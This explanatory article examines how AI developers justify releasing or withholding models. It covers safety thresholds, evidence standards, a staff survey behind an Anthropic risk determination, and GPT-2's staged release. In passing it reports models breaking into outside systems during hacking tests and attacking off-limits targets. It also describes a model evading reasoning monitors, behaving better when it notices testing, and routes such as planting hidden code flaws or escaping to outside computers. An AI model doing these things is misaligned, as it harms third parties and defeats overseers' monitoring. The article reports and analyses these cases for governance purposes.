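# Safety Reasons and Actual Capabilities in Decisions to Release or Withhold AI Systems

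## What is a safety rationale, and when does it fit what a system can do?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large models that write text and computer code, answer expert questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer unaided. A company's choice about who may use such a model, and how, is a deployment decision, and the safety reason the company gives publicly for that choice is a safety rationale. A company that releases a model might argue that it is too weak to do serious harm, or that it is strong but well guarded. A company that withholds a model on safety grounds argues, in effect, that it could do serious harm and is not guarded well enough.

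Outsiders mostly have to take these reasons on trust, at least at first. They cannot run an unreleased model, and when they do get access, the model's protections are usually switched on. A rationale can therefore fail to match the system's actual abilities for some time before anyone outside the company notices.

### Forms of deployment

The widest form of release is open weights, in which the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run it, alter it and strip out its protections, and nobody can recall it. Many companies instead keep the numbers on their own servers and offer the model to the public through an app or a programming interface, where they can watch how people use it, block accounts or switch it off. A company can also restrict access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, keep the model for its own staff,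 or not use it at all. Staged release means moving through such steps one at a time and watching the effects before the next, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

One model can be in several of these positions at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6 Astra broadly on 3 September 2026, although it was the first OpenAI model to reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reserved the model's use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders to follow.

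A model with tools and a network connection can do damage from inside the laboratory, but internal use is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI then halted part of its training for two weeks, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections.

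### Where the reasons appear

Most people learn of a safety rationale from an announcement, which is short and leaves out most of the evidence. The system card, which the developer publishes with a model, contains the test results and describes the protections. A risk report is broader and gives the company's argument for how much risk all its models pose, including those that only its staff use. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and aims to make it more thorough than its system cards. It may redact the public version but must acknowledge each redaction.

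Executives' remarks are the least precise, though sometimes the frankest. When Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, the document referred to a "collective action problem". An executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as relayed in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

A more precise safety statement does not necessarily carry more legal weight. Investors can sue over a false statement about a safety threshold in a securities filing, even if it is only one sentence long. Some companies also keep separate documents for different purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with Californian and European law, alongside an older voluntary policy that goes beyond legal requirements.

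Readers can learn different things depending on which of these documents they open. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements Anthropic made on consecutive days in November 2026 about a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amended prospectus filed a day later, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this because it counts the threshold as met if Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling, provided that automation of research plausibly explains much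 of it. Still, someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood the company's position, even if every sentence in the card was accurate.

### Four kinds of rationale

Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that safety cases for advanced AI typically argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that protections would stop the harm anyway, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. These correspond to inability, safeguard and conduct claims. Developers also make marginal-risk claims, which compare their system with what others already offer.

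An inability claim is the simplest to state, and one good demonstration can refute it. It is only as strong as the elicitation behind it, meaning the testers' effort to get the model's best performance. It also becomes harder to support as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on judgements more subjective than the company would like. It therefore did not rely on the inability claim alone, and also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

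A safeguard claim can still hold if the model turns out to be capable of harm, because it rests on refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. The relevant evidence is how well these protections withstand attack. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker will try more than once. If attempts were independent, which they surely are not quite, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the refusals at least once. This is why OpenAI backs up the refusals with further filters and account monitoring, and why the refusal rate alone is limited evidence of how well the safeguards work.

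Conduct claims concern what a system tends to do in use, including when nobody malicious is involved. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In the same overview, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Because this safeguard works best on a model that is not trying to evade it, the safeguard claim depends partly on the conduct claim. OpenAI responds that the evasion occurred largely when Astra was instructed to do it, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

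Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This can be true even of a very dangerous model. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. It also requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, whenever the marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Stelling and colleagues found several developers measuring risk against competitors and warned that this could collectively weaken standards. This could happen because each company's release becomes part of the baseline against which the next release is judged.

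### Capability, conduct, uplift and risk

These arguments are about different quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them. Capability is what a system can do when someone makes a competent effort to get it to do it. Conduct is what it tends to do. Uplift is how much it improves a person's ability to do something, compared with the tools they already had. As a rough formula:

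uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success with the earlier tools)

A model may answer advanced virology questions yet give a virologist almost no uplift, because the virologist already knows the answers. Measured uplift also depends on which earlier tools the model is compared with. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. When the baseline is fixed in this way, a rival's release of a similar model does not reduce measured uplift, as it would in a marginal-risk claim.

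Risk is the likelihood and severity of actual harm, given a system's abilities, its conduct, its protections, and the people who have access to it. One OpenAI experiment shows how poorly capability can predict risk. The company took the hardest tasks from the hacking test behind the Hugging Face breach and added nearby targets that the models were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests. Astra, a much better hacker, never did. When the two models act on their own under those conditions, the weaker one is the greater risk. If a skilled criminal had versions of both with the refusals removed, Astra would probably be the greater risk.

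### How safety policies use thresholds

Most large developers have published a policy that ties the protections a model needs to its abilities. The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must have specified protections in place or stop. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, at version 3.0 when METR made its comparison, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August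 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but in September it still judged Astra by the existing levels.

Anthropic's policy, at version 3.4 since July 2026, ties the company's decisions to a model's capabilities more loosely than earlier versions did. Those versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. The current one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause, the ones with the weakest protections set the pace. It does promise to delay development if it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy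 v3*, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Vague policies were common across the industry before that rewrite. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. The scores cover written commitments, not practice. But outsiders can check a threshold only if its wording is definite, and the company itself makes the first judgment about whether a model has crossed it.

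### Four ways a rationale can miss

- The company overstates the danger. Critics accused OpenAI of this when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019.
- The company understates the danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.
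- The reason was true and has gone out of date. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level; by 1 September it had concluded that Astra was.
- The stated reason is not the operative one. A company might, for instance, cite the danger of misuse when what it really lacks is the computing power to serve the model to the public.

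A company that understates a danger leaves people without protections they need, while one that overstates it keeps a useful tool from people who would have used it well. Even a justified restriction prevents some good uses. OpenAI acknowledged, in a statement covered by Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

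Whether a company's conclusion was correct and whether its published evidence established it are separate questions. A company may be right about a danger but publish almost nothing that would let an outsider confirm it, perhaps because the details would help attackers. It may also publish careful tests and still be wrong.

A mismatch between a company's safety rationale and what its system can do does not show bad faith. Tests miss abilities that users later find, and capability thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic revised the definition of its research-automation threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". For example, AI tools might speed up research dramatically while overall progress held steady because other sources of progress were drying up. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold. A reasonable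 person could have decided otherwise, and would then have called the company's statement an understatement. To show bad faith, a critic needs evidence of what the company knew or believed when it gave the reason.

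## How can an outsider check a stated reason against test evidence?

An outsider typically has an announcement and a system card that may run to two hundred pages, but cannot run the model without its protections. That is still enough to check a good deal. The outsider can start by identifying what the company claimed and which test result would have forced it to claim something else, because a score means little until both are known.

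### The steps in order

1. Write down the exact claim, its date and the version of the model. Developers test several versions during training, and the released one can differ from all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers several of these "snapshots", including some without safety training, and many of its dangerous-ability results come from whichever snapshot did best. That is a cautious choice. A developer that tested only an early snapshot and then released a stronger one would know much less about what it had released.

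2. Decide whether it is an inability, safeguard, conduct or marginal-risk claim, because this determines which evidence counts. A high refusal rate does nothing for an inability claim. It can even mislead, since a model tested with its refusals switched on may get a low score simply by declining to answer.

3. State what result would refute the claim, and find out when the company chose its threshold. In one trial, experts used Opus 4.6 to help plan the reconstruction of a virus. Anthropic had originally planned to treat an average below 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as a warning sign, and later changed the figure to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. The experts' plans averaged 6.6 errors, so the change made no difference that time.

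4. Collect the scores, the scores of people who took the same test, and the details of elicitation. Opus 4.6 got 48% on a virology test, which sounds mediocre until one learns that experts averaged 22%. Elicitation matters for the opposite reason: a poor score may be the testers' fault.

5. Ask whether the scores bear on the claim. Many are from rule-out tests, where developers treat a model's failure as a sign that it lacks the dangerous ability. These tests work in one direction only. A model that fails an easy test is probably weak, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Once models reach saturation, scoring so high that the test no longer separates safe from dangerous, an inability claim needs other support.

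6. Look for evidence that the company did not produce, for example from outside evaluators, government testers or customers who have used the model since its release.

7. Give two verdicts, one on whether the conclusion is true and one on whether the published evidence establishes it. Someone deciding how worried to be about a model needs the first. The second is more useful for deciding how far to trust the company's next report.

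### What a company should publish

An outsider can do the middle steps only if the company publishes enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six groups. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop it. The first version covers question-and-answer and task-based tests of chemical and biological ability, though they expect much of it to carry over to tests of hacking and AI research.

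| Group | Criteria | What a reader should find |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and misuse scenario that the test concerns, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, the origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the protections active during the test, and the techniques for getting the model's best performance |
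| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the test and who they were, or else a reason for leaving people out and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion and its link to the evidence, what would have falsified it, forecasts, the time allowed for interpreting results before deployment, and any notable disagreements |

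A reviewer gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. Some criteria are alternatives (human or automatic graders, for instance), so no test has to meet all 28. The information has to be in the report itself. If a company uses a published test but leaves out the expert scores that the test's designers obtained, it gets no credit for them. A company can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

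The request for rule-in and rule-out scores is probably the most useful part for checking a claim that a model can't do something. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. The company in the example registers in advance that it would treat a score below 60% as strong evidence against expert-level ability, and a score of 60% or more as only minor evidence for it, because multiple-choice questions are easier than helping with real laboratory work. Having registered this, the company can't see a score of 63% and then decide that it is reassuring.

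A STREAM score measures how well a company describes its tests, not whether the tests were good or the system is safe. A company could get full marks for a perfect description of badly flawed tests, though readers could then find the flaws.

### Three reports against the standard

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports before the standard existed. All three analysts had helped to write the standard. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and then settled their differences in a meeting with the third. They sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams for comment.

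Across all their tests, the three reports at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in the tally, and they fully satisfied eight for at least one test. Each individual test did much worse. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result on a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

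Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the same virology test, but they left out different information about the results. Only Google DeepMind printed confidence intervals, but it omitted the expert scores that the other two printed. Without those scores, readers could not see how its model compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the rest, although one comparison set the model's score on an easier format against people's scores on a harder one. A test's format can also hide progress between models. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 tied at 59% on a single-answer version of the virology test, but o3 led by 44% to 35% on the harder version that the test's designers recommend.

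None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No company gave a sample question, full details of its elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. Anthropic came closest to giving such conditions by publishing a threshold for most individual tests, but it did not explain which combination of results would change its overall verdict. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, since nobody yet knows how much weight each test deserves. They suggest that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk, and remain free to revise that set. Until companies do this, outsiders have to work out for themselves at step 3 what result would count as a refutation, and a company can reply that it would have interpreted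 that result differently.

This was a small study of one kind of test in one field, and Reed and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree with some of their scores. They also have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. But they deliberately chose reports among the most detailed of their day. Some other companies had published no report for their main models, or too little to compare.

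### Safety cases

Even when tests are perfectly described, an argument is still needed to connect their scores to the conclusion, and a safety case is one way to provide it. The writer splits the main claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. Critics can then say exactly which part they reject. In February 2026 Anthropic made roughly this kind of argument about the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of organisations that rely on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight routes to harm, such as planting hidden flaws in code or escaping to outside computers. It also makes four general claims, among them that testing found no dangerous, consistent goals and that the model could not have undermined those tests. When METR (2026) reviewed a separate report containing the sabotage argument, it could therefore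 challenge a specific claim. It thought the tests of the model's goals might be less sensitive than Anthropic believed, because a model may behave better when it notices it is being tested. METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

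The February risk report also has a five-page section on automated research, with a much simpler argument. Anthropic worries that a model able to do research and development by itself could speed up a technical field so much that the balance of power shifts suddenly or people lose control. It is most concerned about AI research, because progress there produces still better models. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not do this and that the risk of a catastrophe was therefore "very low".

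The claim covers Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models as of February 2026, but not the later Claude Mythos Preview. It rests entirely on inability, since Anthropic attributed the low risk to the model's "capability limitations". Anthropic's summary called the model "far from" able to fully automate research in key fields, while the body of the section said it was "not at (or very close to)" that point. The model's system card described "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". These statements are compatible because the card is about a lower bar, replacing one entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of the evidence also concerns that lower bar. This is sensible, because a model that can't do a junior researcher's job surely can't automate research in a whole field, but the argument only works if the evidence about the junior job is good.

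Anthropic had built automated tests for this purpose, and by February the model had passed most of them.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 with an experimental setup |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 at best |
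| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | About 21 and 22 at best in two variants |
| Scaled-down AI research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Forecasting, hard variant (lower is better) | Error of 5.3 | 5.86 at best |
| Writing a compiler for a new language, complex cases | 90% | 66% |
| Fixing hard software bugs | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 |

The model fell short on the last three, so the tests still had some value. But the bug-fixing test was for a "checkpoint" at a much lower level of ability, whose requirements Anthropic had already met. The model fell just short of this checkpoint while passing most of the tests for the level above, which suggests that neither set of tests measures ability reliably. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the dangerous level, and planned to drop them. It called the case for ruling out that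 level "more tenuous than for any previous model", and based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 of its own technical staff.

The survey question was whether the model could, with more than 50% probability, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks). At first, eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had all either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was 0 out of 16.

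Anthropic had a reason to go back to the five, because several had given other answers that fitted badly with their first one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the reviewers had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though they saw only summaries of the conversations. They still worried that people might feel pushed towards a low-risk answer when a colleague writes to them directly. Anthropic also singled out the people whose answers implied higher risk, although one of the eleven who answered "unlikely" might also have misread the question. The follow-up could therefore reduce the number of worried staff but had little chance of increasing it.

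One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the reply as a no. METR objected that the answer was missing, and that the accurate result was fifteen people below 50% and one unknown. The risk report's section on automated research also left out the five people's first answers, which appeared only in the system card. METR updated its review, assuming that Anthropic would correct the count. As of 26 May 2026, the changelog on Anthropic's policy page did not mention a corrected report.

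METR found smaller problems with the form's framing. Its title included "ASL 4", the name of the safety level at issue, and its opening line told staff that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee could easily have guessed which answer was expected. The form also specified "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic left that word out of the risk report, so the published result sounded slightly stronger than it was.

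### What sixteen answers can exclude

METR's more serious complaint was about the available answers, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people privately put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, they would all choose that answer, and Anthropic would get a unanimous 0 out of 16. It would get the same result if they all put the chance at 0.1%. Asking more people would not fix this. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

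The small sample is a separate problem. Suppose that a share p of Anthropic's technical staff believed that the model could do the job, and that the company picked 16 people at random. The chance that none of the 16 would be believers is

(1 − p)¹⁶

If one in six of the staff were believers, the chance of finding none among 16 people would be about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, then, 0 out of 16 is consistent with up to 17% of the staff disagreeing with the company's conclusion. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 people, all answering no. The first answers, with five believers out of 16, give a 95% range of roughly 11% to 59% for the whole staff.

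Even these figures overstate how much the survey can show, because they treat the 16 people as a random sample, and the share who believe something doesn't show who is right. Sixteen people at one company, using much the same tools, are likely to share blind spots. On the test of speeding up low-level code, for example, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best result, so someone who had used only the standard scaffold would probably have underestimated the model. METR especially doubted that staff could judge the upper limit of a model they had not used much, and its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of people's reports about how AI affects their work. Anthropic had surveyed heavy users before, but their work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time it included people from other roles, some of whom may have known the model less well.

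### METR's two verdicts

For each major claim, METR rates whether the company explains its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself agrees, using outside evidence if necessary. For the first two ratings, "sufficient" means METR found at most minor problems. A "significant" issue introduces meaningful uncertainty but does not overturn the report's main conclusion, and a "critical" issue means METR significantly disagrees with that conclusion.

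METR rated the reasoning behind Anthropic's main conclusion as having significant issues, partly because of the survey. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, since the conclusion also covered fields such as weapons research. It also pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. In the same section of its report, Anthropic defined the dangerous ability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but almost all its evidence was about full automation. The exception was an estimate, in which Anthropic had low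 confidence, that its models had been improving at a fairly steady rate. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether a lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own estimate of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and early results from another test, called MirrorCode. The public had also been using the model for months, and METR knew of no credible report that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence, because many companies want to automate their research, and somebody would probably have noticed if an ordinary subscription had been enough. It is not conclusive, because a company that succeeded might keep quiet. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes, under terms that let Anthropic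 veto the review. METR found this material helpful but still thought it needed the outside evidence.

METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original risk report. It found no critical issues, but this is a limited endorsement of the report, because a critical issue is by definition one that makes METR reject the conclusion, and outside evidence had already persuaded METR that the conclusion was right. Without that evidence, METR would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had been unsatisfactory.

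An outsider could reach a similarly split judgment from the system card alone. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under its existing protections, but thought the system for making such decisions had "broken down". He responded "Yikes" to the use of a staff survey, though he considered every other company's system worse.

The months of public use came after the February release, so they could not have supported the decision to release the model. By late April, they had helped METR judge that Anthropic had been right. If a company withholds a model, there is no evidence from public use, and outsiders have to rely more on what the company publishes and on any testers it lets in.

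## Was GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Hugh Zhang, in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), believed this was the first time an AI lab had refused to open up its work on safety grounds. The decision is easier to check than most because OpenAI published the full model nine months later, along with much of the evidence it had collected since the announcement.

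### The announcement and the headlines

GPT-2 repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, so it can continue an opening that a user types. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, but the method was much the same. It could continue a story for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. On subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half its continuations were reasonable.

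OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. The company therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

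OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not contain the words "too dangerous to release". By the next day, the Independent had attributed that judgment to OpenAI in an article titled *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). The Verge's account of the dispute quoted another headline, which described the system as "kept locked up for the good of humanity". Miles Brundage, then a research scientist at OpenAI, asked people to distinguish "what we said from what others said". He also conceded that the company should have separated GPT-2's own abilities more precisely from the risks of text generators in general.

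The headlines had some basis, since a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse does think it too dangerous to release for now. But they left out OpenAI's doubt and its admission that others could build the same thing. In 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still presented "too dangerous to release" as OpenAI's own declaration.

### Four sizes in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it announced a staged release, with larger versions to follow as it learned more about the smaller ones.

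| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published or shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; access to the two largest models for research partners |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector for GPT-2's writing |

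(OpenAI at first gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models, so older articles refer to 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Nobody can recall open weights, so OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest. The public could experiment with a weaker model while OpenAI and its partners studied the stronger ones.

### Would readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran the most informative tests, which measured whether readers found GPT-2's articles credible. In the early tests, a person picked the best samples, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI released the third version of GPT-2 in August, and wrote in the same post that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

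*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes Kreps and McCain's account of a follow-up study that removed the human editor. OpenAI used each of the three larger models to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A program then removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. Two hundred people per model, recruited online, each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

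The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The full model's score equals almost exactly 3 out of 4 on each question. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. Many readers couldn't follow the logic of their story, and one complained that it had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars, but none suggested that a machine had written the text.

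OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the last one. The gap is fair evidence about marginal risk, but the baseline was a model that OpenAI itself had released three months earlier. The study also measured only whether people believed the articles, which is one part of uplift. A propagandist can already hire someone to write believable articles. GPT-2 might have made them much cheaper to produce, but the ratings can't show whether it did.

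### Detectors and extremists

If platforms could reliably spot machine-written text, its credibility would matter less. A simple detector was 88% accurate on the smallest model's writing but 74% accurate on the largest model's (guessing would give 50%). OpenAI then built a stronger detector from another language model, RoBERTa, that was about 95% accurate on text from the full GPT-2.

A detector that is right 95% of the time about both human and machine-written text would still make too many mistakes to be used alone on a whole website. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written, it would catch 9,500 of those 10,000 posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% accuracy or better, and said that platforms would have to combine detectors with human judgment and metadata such as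 posting patterns. An adversary could also make detection harder by retraining the generator. When OpenAI retrained it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its earlier detectors fell to 76%.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They trained it further on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and compared the vocabulary and topics of the results. Each version quickly picked up the language of its sources, with some lapses. For example, the white supremacist version once produced text calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of its sources quoted opposing arguments to refute them. Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, also mostly failed to detect text from the retrained versions, though the sample was small.

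This showed that GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda, but not that it would help extremists much. Anyone with enough propaganda to train a model can also repost it. The Middlebury team planned to survey experts and ordinary readers on whether they could tell the generated text from real propaganda, but had not done so when OpenAI released the full model.

### The search for actual misuse

OpenAI also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, and a few explicit plans, but no malicious code and no sign that these people had the skill to go further. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to media coverage. If they were right, the alarm over GPT-2 had attracted some would-be abusers.

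In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It admitted that it could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The public also didn't have OpenAI's full model during those nine months, so the finding applies mainly to the smaller versions. It is relevant to the full model only because the 774-million-parameter version, public since August, was nearly as convincing.

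The findings are an odd basis for a release, because readers believed the text, detectors were not good enough, and extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI had never said what results would make it withhold the full model, so an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the tests. The considerations that favoured release were the small step up from the previous model, the lack of visible misuse, the useful applications people had found (such as completing code and correcting grammar), and the ability of others to now build the same thing.

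### Two master's students

In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the third model, a team at Brown University published its own version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reported that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had replicated many of OpenAI's results. The team adapted the published code for Grover and rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had upvoted. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, and Google provided the machines. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests.

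OpenAI should have expected this. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that a copy would take at least a couple of months and cost $50,000 in computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had yet released a full-sized version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of that size and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He conceded in an *Addendum* that releasing his version would have had less impact than releasing the original.

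OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to gain time and had never claimed that it could keep the model from everyone. It got about six months before anyone published a comparable model, so the replication does not prove that withholding GPT-2 was pointless, as is often argued. After the replication, though, the safety case for withholding was very weak, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy. OpenAI still waited until November, by which time other groups had released larger models. It gave a different reason for this delay, saying it wanted to complete a full test of staged release for others to learn from.

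### The objections and OpenAI's reply

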